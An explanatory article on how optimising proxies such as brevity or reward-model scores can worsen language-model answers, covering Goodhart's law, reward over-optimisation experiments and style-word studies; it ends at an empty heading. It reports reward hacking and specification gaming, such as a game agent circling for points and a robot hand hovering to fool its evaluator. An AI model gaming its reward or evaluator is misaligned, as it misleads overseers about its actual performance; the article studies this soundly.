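# Telling a language model to be concise or precise: how optimising a stated quality measure can make answers worse

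## What it means to tell a model to optimise a quality measure

People often steer a language model by naming a quality they want in its answers. A user adds "be concise" to a question, or a developer puts "give precise answers" in a product's standing instructions. A company may also train a model to give answers that score well on some measure of helpfulness. The quality or score is a proxy for what these people want, so increasing it does not always make the answers better.

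Suppose someone has poured limescale remover into a stained toilet, sees little improvement, and asks a model "Can I clean my toilet with bleach?" without mentioning the limescale remover. Here are three answers a model could give, made up for the purpose:

| Answer | Words |
|---|---|
| "Yes. Open a window, and never combine bleach with another cleaner: acidic limescale removers and ammonia both make it give off toxic gas." | 23 |
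| "That is a great question, and a clean toilet matters in any home. Yes, bleach is a popular choice that many people use for this purpose. It is a good idea to open a window. It is also important to remember never to combine bleach with another cleaner, since acidic limescale removers and ammonia both make it give off toxic gas. I hope this helps with your cleaning!" | 68 |
| "Yes, bleach works well on toilets." | 6 |

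Ranking the answers by word count, shortest first, puts the 6-word answer first, the 23-word answer second and the 68-word answer last. For someone cleaning the toilet, the 23-word answer is the best and the 6-word answer is the worst. The 6-word answer is true, but it wouldn't stop anyone from pouring bleach onto acid. The 68-word answer is longer than necessary, but it would prevent the accident.

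Both rankings place the 23-word answer above the 68-word one. A user who is tired of 68-word answers has good reason to ask for fewer words, and will probably be pleased with the first cut. Further cuts do harm once the filler is gone, because only the warning is left to shorten.

Word count here is a *proxy measure*, a quantity that someone optimises or requests in place of what they want. The *true objective* is what they want, which here is roughly a clean toilet, no injury and not much reading. Nobody writes the true objective down in full. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed scores, calls a proxy misspecified if it fails to preserve the order of preference that the true objective would give. Word count gets that order wrong for two of the three pairs of answers, because it ranks the 6-word answer above both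 of the others.

### Goodhart's law

People knew long before language models that a good proxy can become unreliable once it is used to guide decisions. The usual name for this, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In his memoir *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the Bank of England asked him in the late 1960s to find out whether the public's demand for money was predictable. His results, published in 1970, suggested a fairly stable statistical relation between the amount of money people held and their incomes and the interest rate. The Bank then used this work as one argument for lifting direct limits on bank lending, because if the relation held, changes in interest rates would be enough to keep money growth in check.

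The relation broke down within a couple of years. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart attributes much of the excess growth to the new regime, under which banks competed so hard for large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it back. The relation for narrow money, which the Bank had not preferred as its indicator, stayed stable over the same period. Other developed countries had similar trouble, and the relation that broke down worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen to watch.

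Goodhart turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) repeats the 1975 wording, that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart dropped the "tend to" when he recalled the line in 1997. Steele stresses that the regularity may be genuine, but it depends on the institutions in force when people collected the data, and control changes those institutions. Something similar could hold for prose. If short texts are often good, that may be because careful editors cut them, and the correlation is then little reason to expect good writing from a model that cuts because someone asked for fewer words.

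The best-known wording of Goodhart's law came two decades later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Hoskin's *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996) had already stated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), on audit in British universities, reworded it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is easier to remember than Goodhart's, and also stronger. Read literally, it means that no measure stays good once it becomes a target, but plenty do. It is safer to keep Goodhart's 1975 hedge and say that a measure *tends* to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. Later theorists have separated several mechanisms that Strathern's sentence covers.

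### Specification gaming

Goodhart's law concerns what happens to a measure. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title term for behaviour that satisfies the letter of a stated objective but misses the outcome its author intended.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for completing it, but OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to their reappearance. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet its scores averaged 20 percent above those of human players. The researchers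 concluded that people often cannot capture exactly what they want, so they use "imperfect but easily measured proxies", and that this often works well.

A fuller description of the goal would help, but people find it hard to give one even for simple tasks. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a robotic arm that was meant to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. An adequate specification would also have required the red block to be the right way up and in line with the top of the blue one. A good answer to a question about cleaning a toilet with bleach has to meet more conditions than that, including some that depend on what the toilet already contains.

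A better learning algorithm can find an odd solution that a weaker one would miss, so a small error in the specification can do more damage as algorithms improve. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly someone selects or trains outputs for a high score on the measure. Researchers usually call it *reward hacking* when a model games a score that its developers use in training, or one that it can see while it works.

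### Brevity, concision and the meanings of "precise"

*Brevity* is a low word count, which a computer can check without understanding the text. *Concision* is saying what the reader needs in few words, so checking it requires some idea of who the reader is. The 6-word answer about bleach is the briefest of the three, but the 23-word answer is the most concise because the 6-word one leaves out something the reader needed.

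Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives two answers to a question about sleeping better. The short one, from an early language model, is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a quiet, dark bedroom. The long one has headings, a numbered plan for tonight, a list of daily habits, and a last line suggesting a clinician if the problem is persistent or severe. Lambert uses the pair to illustrate format, but it also shows that length alone doesn't determine which answer is more concise. The short answer may be all that someone who slept badly once needs, but it leaves out the suggestion to see a clinician, which is probably what someone who has slept badly for months needs most.

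"Precise" is harder to interpret because people use it in at least three senses, and an answer can improve in one while getting worse in another. *Factual precision* is the share of an answer's claims that are correct, so an answer with nine correct claims out of ten has a precision of 90 percent. Precision can also mean exact wording or figures, such as "14 March" instead of "in the spring". Finally, it can mean selectivity, or reporting only what is certain or important.

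A more exact answer can easily be less factually precise. Suppose a model's only evidence is that a town had roughly 40,000 people in 1900. The answer "about 40,000" is true, though inexact. "41,327" looks more precise but is almost certainly wrong, since nothing in the evidence supports the last digits. This is *false exactness*, a more specific figure, date or name than the evidence supports. A model can also be too vague. If it answers "more than a thousand", it makes one correct claim, so its factual precision is perfect, but the user learns almost nothing.

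Selectivity has a different drawback, which is that the model can leave out things the reader needs. Suppose a lawyer asks a model to point out the risky clauses in a contract that has ten of them. If the model flags four clauses, all of them risky, its factual precision is 100 percent and its *recall*, the share of the risky clauses it found, is 40 percent. If it flags twelve clauses and nine are risky, its factual precision is 75 percent and its recall is 90 percent. A lawyer who is very worried about missing a clause would prefer the longer list, despite its three errors. But if the lawyer types "be precise" and the model drops every doubtful clause, the list becomes more like the shorter one, and anyone who checks only factual precision will see an improvement.

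### Acting through the prompt and acting through training

People can apply a measure to a language model through the text they give it or through the way they train it.

A prompt is the text a language model receives before it answers. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for using them. The procedure takes the text so far, computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. When a user adds "be concise" to the prompt, the probabilities change and the model gives a different answer. The weights don't change, so the old behaviour returns if the user starts afresh without those words. Developers can also add text to the prompt by writing a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that they place before the user's messages. A phrase in the system prompt applies to every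 conversation in the product, including those with users who would never have asked for it.

A model told to be concise or precise produces the sort of text that, given its training, tends to follow such an instruction. This need not be the shortest or most accurate text it could produce, because the model doesn't count words or check claims unless it writes a draft and reviews it, as many current models can. A single phrase therefore usually exerts only mild optimisation pressure. The pressure rises if someone generates fifty answers and keeps the shortest, or gives the model a score and lets it revise.

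Training changes the weights themselves. Lambert describes the best-known recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in three steps:

1. Developers train a language model that can follow users' questions.
2. They collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, and use them to train a *reward model*, a separate model that takes a question and an answer and returns a score.
3. They apply *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and score. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that answers of the high-scoring sort become more likely.

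*Preference training* is the wider term for training a model to give answers that people or a reward model prefer. Some versions train the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Preference training can improve answers considerably. Lambert gives two models the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no preference training, names George W. Bush, then continues with text about a governor of Florida, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had preference training along with other kinds, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Its answer is both shorter and more concise. But Lambert calls the reward used in training "at best a proxy objective", and developers commonly add a penalty for straying far from the starting model to limit over-optimising the reward.

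Where the reward comes from affects how it goes wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward model has to reduce many different human preferences to one number. An authoritative tone or tidy formatting, which raters often happened to approve of, can then raise the score by itself. Length alone can also raise it, an effect known as length bias. Raters can also misjudge what they see. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the human evaluator.

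Developers can replace the human raters with an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores or compares answers. Researchers also use LLM judges to evaluate finished models. A judge can score far more answers than people can, but training won't penalise the flaws it misses. Automatic checkers, such as tests for computer code, don't depend on taste, but they can check fewer things. A checker that tests only the final answer to a mathematics problem gives a lucky guess the same mark as a sound derivation.

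Training on a measure generally pushes a model to optimise it far more strongly than a phrase in a prompt does. The resulting habits appear whether or not anyone asks for them, so users cannot remove them by deleting a line from the prompt. A user who types "be concise" may well be countering one of these habits, and how the model responds to the word also depends on its training.

Cutting the answer to the bleach question from 68 words to 23 improved it, but cutting it from 23 to 6 made it dangerous. Both cuts count as progress if we measure only word count. To learn when optimising a named quality helps the user and when it doesn't, we need experiments that measure that quality and, separately, whatever else the user needed from the answer.

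## Why a measure stops tracking quality when it is optimised

Word count ranked the bleach answers correctly while there was filler to cut, and wrongly afterwards. Theorists have tried to work out when such reversals happen. Their usual starting point splits a score into two parts. Let G, the goal, be how good an answer is for the user. Let M, the measure, be the score that someone pushes up, and let ξ (the Greek letter xi) be the discrepancy between the two, so that

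M = G + ξ

An answer can get a high M by being good, by having a large ξ, or both.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, imagine keeping only the top-scoring fraction of a large pool of candidates. Keeping a smaller fraction means applying more optimisation pressure. In most of their results, the discrepancy ξ between the score and true quality G is independent of G, so the score errs just as much on good candidates as on bad ones. The effect of selection on G then depends mainly on how often very large discrepancies occur.

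Suppose first that G and ξ both follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, under which very large values are extremely rare. If M and G have a correlation of ρ, an answer that scores 10 points above average is expected to be 10ρ² points better than average, or 8.1 points if the correlation is 0.9. The score overstates how good the selected answers are, but a higher score still means a better answer on average, however selective the user becomes.

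Now suppose that G lies between 0 and 1, and that ξ follows a power law, under which most discrepancies are small but a few are enormous. As selection gets stricter, the average G of the selected answers rises at first, then falls sharply, back to the average of the whole pool. G can add at most 1 to the score, so only answers with an enormous ξ can get a very high score, and under a power law those are common enough to fill the top places. These answers are selected mostly for their scoring errors, so on average they are no better than answers picked at random. If ξ has a thinner, exponential tail, the average G rises and then levels off.

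An LLM judge's discrepancies might follow a power law if it scored most answers almost correctly but gave top marks to any answer containing a certain rare phrase. A user who picks the best of four answers would almost never see the phrase, but a training run that generates millions of answers would probably produce it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how selective one can safely be in the power-law case. If the measure and the goal G have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top half can already do harm. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14 percent, and safely keeping only the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are rough and depend on G being bounded. In one of their simulations, G also had a power-law tail, though a thinner one than ξ, and harm began only when selection reached about one candidate in four million. When G has the thicker tail, the measure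 becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter. A high correlation across ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence that maximising the measure is safe.

### Strong, weak and benign cases

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that ξ is independent of G. They sort the outcomes by what happens as the bar on M rises without limit:

| Case | Correlation between M and G above the bar | Expected G above the bar |
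|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The benign case occurs when G and ξ are both normally distributed and G varies more than ξ. Answers above a very high threshold all have nearly the same score, so the small differences between their scores give little indication of which answer is better. Strathern's sentence is literally true here, since the measure has ceased to be a good measure, but raising the threshold still improves average quality. A developer who checked the correlation between score and quality only among top-scoring answers could stop optimising too early.

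The condition that G varies more than ξ is important. Write a for the variance of G, b for the variance of ξ and c for their covariance, which is negative when the score overrates bad answers. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the expected G above a high bar m is roughly

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, each extra point of the score M raises quality G by 0.8 of a point. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, which breaks the condition, the same expression for normal variables gives −0.25, so raising the score lowers quality. This happens because the errors are larger than the differences in quality and favour the worse answers, even though none of the errors is enormous.

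Their example of the strong case combines power-law discrepancies with a tendency for the largest ones to fall on the worst candidates. Expected G then drops to zero, the lowest value it can take. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" more loosely, for any negative correlation among the top scores. By the 2025 definitions their rise and fall back to the average counts as weak.)

Neither paper measures the discrepancies of a real language-model score, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice. Until someone measures the discrepancies for a given score, the theory describes the possible outcomes but doesn't predict which one will occur.

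### Four mechanisms

Knowing why a measure stops tracking a goal can help when their distributions are unknown. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which this happens, which often occur together.

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise in the score. Suppose a user generates fifty answers and keeps the one that an LLM judge scores highest. That answer is probably good, but it was probably also lucky, so a second judge would probably give it a lower score. Any inexact measure has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, describes it as the easiest form to correct for, because we can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a high score. Discounting gives a more accurate estimate of the chosen answer's quality, though it doesn't find a better answer.

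*Extremal Goodhart* happens when optimisation pushes answers outside the range in which people observed the relation between the measure and quality. Someone who has compared only answers of 20 to 70 words may conclude that shorter is better, but a model that follows this rule down to 6 words is outside that range. The rule may always have been too simple, with an error too small to notice in ordinary answers. Or the relation may change at some boundary, such as the point where no filler is left and each further cut removes content. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden.

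*Causal Goodhart* happens when someone changes a measure without changing what made it correlate with the goal. A writer who gives the exact date of a treaty has usually looked it up, so exact dates in human writing tend to be correct. A model told to give exact dates gives them without looking them up, so the dates can be wrong. By contrast, a user who picks the most exact of several answers by human experts may well get the best-researched one, because picking an answer doesn't change the link between research and exactness. Manheim and Garrabrant's example of causal Goodhart is a teacher who alters test scores, which teaches the pupils nothing and makes the scores useless as a sign of learning.

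*Adversarial Goodhart* involves a second party with its own goals. Suppose a public leaderboard ranks chatbots with an LLM judge that favours long answers. A company that wants a high rank can train its chatbot to write at length, whatever its users prefer. Manheim and Garrabrant call the version in which the second party is offered a reward the cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

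*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection fits the history. Goodhart's monetary relation broke down after the Bank of England changed the rules and commercial banks responded in their own interest, which looks causal and adversarial. But whether or not the regressional kind belongs under Goodhart's law, anyone who uses a noisy score to pick answers will run into it.

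### Value per word: a worked example

Extremal Goodhart needs neither noise nor an opponent. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose an answer of n words gives the reader a value of

V(n) = 100(1 − e^(−n/50))

so that the first words are worth about 2 points each and later words are worth less and less. Suppose also that each word costs the reader 0.5 points of time and effort. The net value is V(n) − 0.5n. It peaks when the next word adds exactly what it costs, which happens when 2e^(−n/50) = 0.5, or n = 50 ln 4, about 69 words.

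A developer who wants concise answers might reward value per word, V(n)/n. This seems sensible because, unlike a plain word count, it takes content into account.

| Words | Value | Value per word | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98.2 | 0.49 | −1.8 |
| 150 | 95.0 | 0.63 | 20.0 |
| 100 | 86.5 | 0.86 | 36.5 |
| 69 | 74.8 | 1.08 | 40.3 |
| 40 | 55.1 | 1.38 | 35.1 |
| 20 | 33.0 | 1.65 | 23.0 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 1.90 | 7.0 |

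Cutting the answer from 200 words to 69 improves both value per word and net value. Below 69 words, value per word keeps rising while net value falls. The 5-word answer has the highest value per word in the table, close to the upper limit of 2, but is worth less to the reader than the 150-word one.

The same thing happens with any concave V that has V(0) = 0. Concave means that each extra word adds no more than the word before it, so the graph of V never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. Take two lengths, m and n, with m shorter than n. The line from the origin to the point (n, V(n)) has height (m/n)V(n) at m words. Therefore

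V(m) ≥ (m/n)V(n)

and dividing both sides by m gives

V(m)/m ≥ V(n)/n

The shorter of two answers always has at least as much value per word as the longer one, and strictly more if the graph curves everywhere, as it does here. A model that maximises this score will therefore write the shortest answer it can. Subtracting 0.5 per word for the reader's time before dividing doesn't change the ranking, because (V(n) − 0.5n)/n equals V(n)/n − 0.5, which lowers every answer's score by the same amount.

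Some answers don't fit these assumptions. Half a recipe may be worth nothing without the remaining steps, so value per word can peak at a moderate length. An answer's value, and therefore its value per word, can also be negative, as it arguably is for the 6-word bleach answer. The ratio is safest where short answers are useless or harmful and someone has scored them that way, and most misleading where they are slightly useful.

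Rewarding net value would avoid the problem, but the developer would have to know how many points to subtract for each word a given reader has to read. At 0.25 points per word, the best length is about 104 words, and at 1 point per word it is about 35. The word "concise" in a prompt doesn't specify which reader the answer is for.

### Qualities that the measure leaves out

Value per word counts everything the reader values, even if it combines value and length badly, but most practical measures leave some qualities out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an AI system whose reward depends on only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute may mean less of another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive necessary and sufficient conditions under which indefinitely optimising any such incomplete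 reward makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

The result depends on its assumptions, especially that resources are limited and that optimisation never stops. A company might cap its support answers at 60 words and reward its model for the number of repair steps they contain. At first the model can make room for more steps by dropping pleasantries. Once those are gone, it can add a step only by removing something useful, such as a warning to unplug the machine. Without the cap, it could add the step and keep the warning. A request for brevity can therefore do harm both by setting up a measure to optimise and by limiting the words available for everything the measure ignores.

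"Arbitrarily low" describes the limit of endless optimisation, and one imperfect prompt involves far less optimisation than that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that utility can be higher if the reward can refer to every attribute, or if the person can revise the reward over time. A user who reads a short draft and asks for the missing warning is informally revising the measure.

### A rare answer with a high score

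A reward that measures the right quality can still go wrong if it also measures something irrelevant. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A model has three possible outputs for a prompt, A, B and C. Acceptability is the probability that an output is acceptable to the people using it. The reward gives 60 percent of the weight to acceptability and 40 percent to a spurious feature that happened to win approval in the training data.

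| Output | Probability before training | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Output C is the worst of the three but has the highest reward. A developer sampling from the untrained model would have little reason to worry, because C appears only once in fifty draws and reward correlates with acceptability at about 0.88 across the model's ordinary outputs.

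Gans assumes that training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The strength of the penalty is λ, so a small λ means strong optimisation pressure. The best policy under this objective multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/λ), where r is its reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Gans gives the expected acceptability before training, 0.743, and its limit as λ goes to zero, 0.4. His formula also gives the values in between:

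| λ | Share of A, B and C | Expected reward | Expected acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77%, 19%, 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.035 | 92%, 2%, 7% | 0.619 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77%, 0%, 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31%, 0%, 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |

Mild pressure mostly replaces B with A, whose reward is 0.14 higher, and this improves the answers. C's reward is only 0.02 higher than A's, so C takes over only when the pressure is strong enough for that small difference to matter. Once λ falls below about 0.008, the trained model is worse than the untrained one. As λ falls from 0.035 to 0.005, expected acceptability drops by 0.31, but a developer who watched only the expected reward would see it rise slowly and steadily, by 0.015 in total.

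Selection has the same effect without any training. If a user draws four outputs from the original model and keeps the one with the highest reward, expected acceptability is 0.84. If the user draws fifty, C is more likely than not to be among them, and expected acceptability drops to 0.58. Gans chose the numbers as an illustration, so they don't indicate how large the effect is in practice.

### Over-optimisation in trained models

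*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurement of this rise and fall in language models. *Over-optimisation* means pushing a measure past the point where the true objective stops improving. Finding that point directly would require a huge number of human judgements, so the researchers replaced the humans with a reward model with 6 billion weights. They called it the "gold" model and defined quality as the score it gave. The gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, then learned from those labels as reward models normally learn from human labels.

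The researchers optimised answers against one of these smaller proxies and used the gold model to check whether the answers improved. In some experiments they used *best-of-n* sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. In others they used reinforcement learning. The answers came from GPT-3-family models, which are now several generations old.

The proxy score kept climbing under both methods, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a statistical measure of how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the starting model. They found that these formulas fit the gold score, R, well:

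- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α reflects how much the answers gain from optimisation at first, and β reflects how quickly the gain fades. Both vary with the method and reward model. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, the answers are no better than they were at the start. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a curve fitted after all the results were known.

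Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores and less decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy learned almost nothing. Gold scores peaked at almost the same distance whether the model writing the answers had 1.2 billion or 6 billion weights, which suggests that the more capable model did not exploit the proxy sooner. The larger model began with better answers and gained less from optimisation. The experiment covered only these two sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models.

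Gao and colleagues used Manheim and Garrabrant's categories to interpret the curves. If normally distributed noise were the only problem, the gold score would rise for as long as the proxy score did. It fell, so something else must have been happening. They mainly suspected extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the answers away from those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. In other experiments with a similar set-up, they had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

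The gold model made the experiment possible but is also its main weakness, because it stands in for people and may share some of the proxies' mistakes. If both score a confident tone too highly, the experiment will count extra confidence as an improvement. The experiment also doesn't measure any gap between what human raters choose and what they want. The researchers saw similar curves in a second set-up, in which a model answered questions using a web browser, but they warned that their formulas might fail for models able to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

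Later theory has weakened the case for judging safety by a model's distance from its starting point. Gao and colleagues had already found that reinforcement learning moves a model much further than best-of-n does for a similar gain, so the same distance can correspond to different gains under different methods. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a 2024 proof that, if the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy close to the starting model combines an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a low true reward. Training won't necessarily find such a policy, but the proof is a reason to be cautious about relying only on limits to a model's drift.

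The position paper *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers can't predict the point at which optimisation becomes harmful. Gao and colleagues were able to predict parts of their curves because they had a gold score to fit them to. A developer whose only measure is the proxy has no such score.

### Over-optimisation and overfitting

People sometimes confuse over-optimisation with *overfitting*, which happens when a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of examples and the true objective includes the score on examples nobody has collected yet. Maier and colleagues make a similar distinction between errors that come from finite data and errors in the objective itself, which would remain even if training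 worked perfectly.

A developer can distinguish overfitting from a flawed measure by applying the same measure to new questions. Suppose a model has learned to answer a thousand training questions in under 20 words. If it gives long answers to new questions, it has overfitted, and more varied training questions would probably help. If its new answers are just as short but leave out warnings that readers need, the measure is the problem. Training it on more questions scored by word count would only make it leave out warnings more consistently.

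The distinction is less clear when the measure is a trained model. A reward model learns from a finite set of comparisons and can overfit to them, and a language model trained against it can then exploit the resulting errors. This is presumably part of why more comparisons helped in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. In one test, training the reward model on four times as much data clearly improved gold scores, while four passes over the original data made no difference.

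## What a style word in a prompt changes besides the trait it names

A language model told to "be formal" writes the sort of text that goes with that word. The word gives the model no score to raise, unlike a reward model.

Contracts and official letters are formal, but they also tend to have long words and long sentences, so a model that has learned from them may supply all three when the user wants only the formality. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to make a social-media post both more formal and easier to read. The model made it more formal but harder to read. A remark about something that happened "last night past midnight" became "The aforementioned incident transpired last night, subsequent to the stroke of midnight".

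Two traits are *entangled* if asking a model to change one tends to change the other. A *side effect* is a change in a trait that the model was not asked to change.

### Goodhart's law or a misread request

Suppose a user notices that colleagues who write concisely also know their subject, and asks a model for concise answers, hoping to get expert ones. This is an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law, because the user is treating concision as a proxy for expertise, and the model can write short sentences without the knowledge that usually lies behind them.

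Suppose a user wants a full answer without filler, and types "concise" because that is the quickest way to ask for it. If the model cuts the reasoning along with the filler, the problem is that it misread the request, not that anyone optimised a measure too far. "Concise" has several meanings, and training makes the model more likely to choose one the user didn't intend.

When a prompt names one trait and the answer loses another, it is often hard to tell whether the model misread the user or the two traits compete. If the model misread the user, naming the missing trait as well should restore it with little effect on the first. If the traits compete, for example because a short answer has no room for the evidence that makes it look expert, naming both can only produce a compromise.

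### Twelve style words

For *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 127 research papers describing 342 chatbots and found that 52 percent of the chatbots had only one style word in their prompts. They chose 12 of the most common style words to test: concise, expert, helpful, empathetic, friendly, detailed, engaging, curious, polite, impartial, outgoing and efficient.

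The prompts were the opening messages of 200 conversations. Half were requests for help, such as explaining a chemical reaction, and half were everyday remarks. A model received each message with its topic and an instruction such as "Please be concise in your response". It also answered without a style instruction, to give a neutral answer for comparison. The three models were OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and two smaller ones, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B. The dataset contains 12,200 responses.

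An LLM judge, again Qwen3-8B, then compared each styled answer with the neutral answer to the same message. For each of the 12 traits, such as expert or helpful, it had to pick the answer that showed more of that trait, with no ties allowed. A win rate of 50 percent therefore means the style word made no difference on balance.

Most words had their intended effect, but "concise" answers won only 25.6 percent of comparisons on expertise and 23.2 percent on helpfulness. "Efficient" answers won 33.8 percent on helpfulness, even though the two words are near-synonyms and each made the answer shorter than the neutral one in about four out of five comparisons.

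Some of the effects ran in only one direction. "Expert" answers won 66 percent of comparisons on efficiency, but "efficient" answers lost more than 60 percent of theirs on expertise. A simple correlation between the two traits would not explain this, because asking for either would then raise both. The two words may lead the model to imitate different kinds of writer. An imitated expert may get to the point quickly, while an imitated efficient person may sound like a hurried clerk.

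Side effects can also be good. Answers prompted to be "helpful" won 59 percent of comparisons on efficiency and 62.9 percent on detail, although neither trait was requested.

### Length and the judge

Cho and colleagues used no human raters, and there is good reason to suspect that their judge sometimes mistook length for expertise. The judge was a small model that had to choose a winner even when two answers were equally expert, and length is an easy way to break a tie. Half of the messages were small talk, such as "Excuse me. Is this seat taken?", and it is hard to imagine an expert answer to those. Side effects were generally stronger on small talk than on requests for help.

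Length can't explain all of these results. "Expert" answers were usually longer than neutral ones, and the judge correctly tended to find them less concise, so it wasn't choosing the longer answer for every trait. If only length mattered, "concise" and "efficient" answers should also have lost about equally often on helpfulness. The judge may have preferred "expert" answers on efficiency because they packed more information into each sentence, or it may have credited generally impressive answers with any positive trait. Comparing answers of equal length would help to separate these explanations, but the researchers report no such comparison.

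A longer answer also has more room to display knowledge, so the judge may be right that it looks more expert. That wouldn't show that the short answer is less accurate, because accuracy has to be tested by checking the facts. Whether looking less expert matters depends on the user. A pharmacist confirming a dose probably doesn't mind a plain answer, but someone deciding whether to trust unfamiliar advice may want to see the reasoning.

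Win rates don't measure how large a difference is. If every concise answer seemed slightly less expert than its neutral counterpart, a perfect judge would give the concise answers a win rate of zero.

The effects also varied between models, which the averages don't show. They were only weak for GPT-5-mini on requests for help, but strong for Qwen3-8B on both kinds of message. GPT-5-mini dates from 2025, so the 25.6 percent figure is a poor guide to how "concise" affects a large model released in 2026.

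### A brief chatbot and its human users

A terse chatbot can leave people worse off even if they don't rate it as less helpful. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked 312 people to find an embassy on a map with help from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Half of them, chosen at random, got a friendly version, and the rest got a brief, direct one that described the same route.

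Users of the direct version rated their satisfaction with the conversation lower, at 95.9 against 101.9 on a scale from 19 to 133. They also found the embassy less often (62 percent against 76 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for that difference runs from 4 to 24 percentage points, so the effect could be small. The two groups did not differ significantly when rating whether the chatbot had helped them solve the task effectively, so a developer who relied on this rating alone could have missed the difference in success.

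The experiment doesn't isolate brevity, because the friendly version also encouraged people, sometimes mentioned nearby landmarks and repeated its instructions when someone seemed confused. The repetition alone may explain much of the difference in success. Another 158 people received plain written directions, one step at a time, with no chatbot. They had the highest success rate of the three groups, so friendliness wasn't needed to do well at this task. The direct chatbot may have done worse because it left out help that its users needed.

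### Asking for both traits

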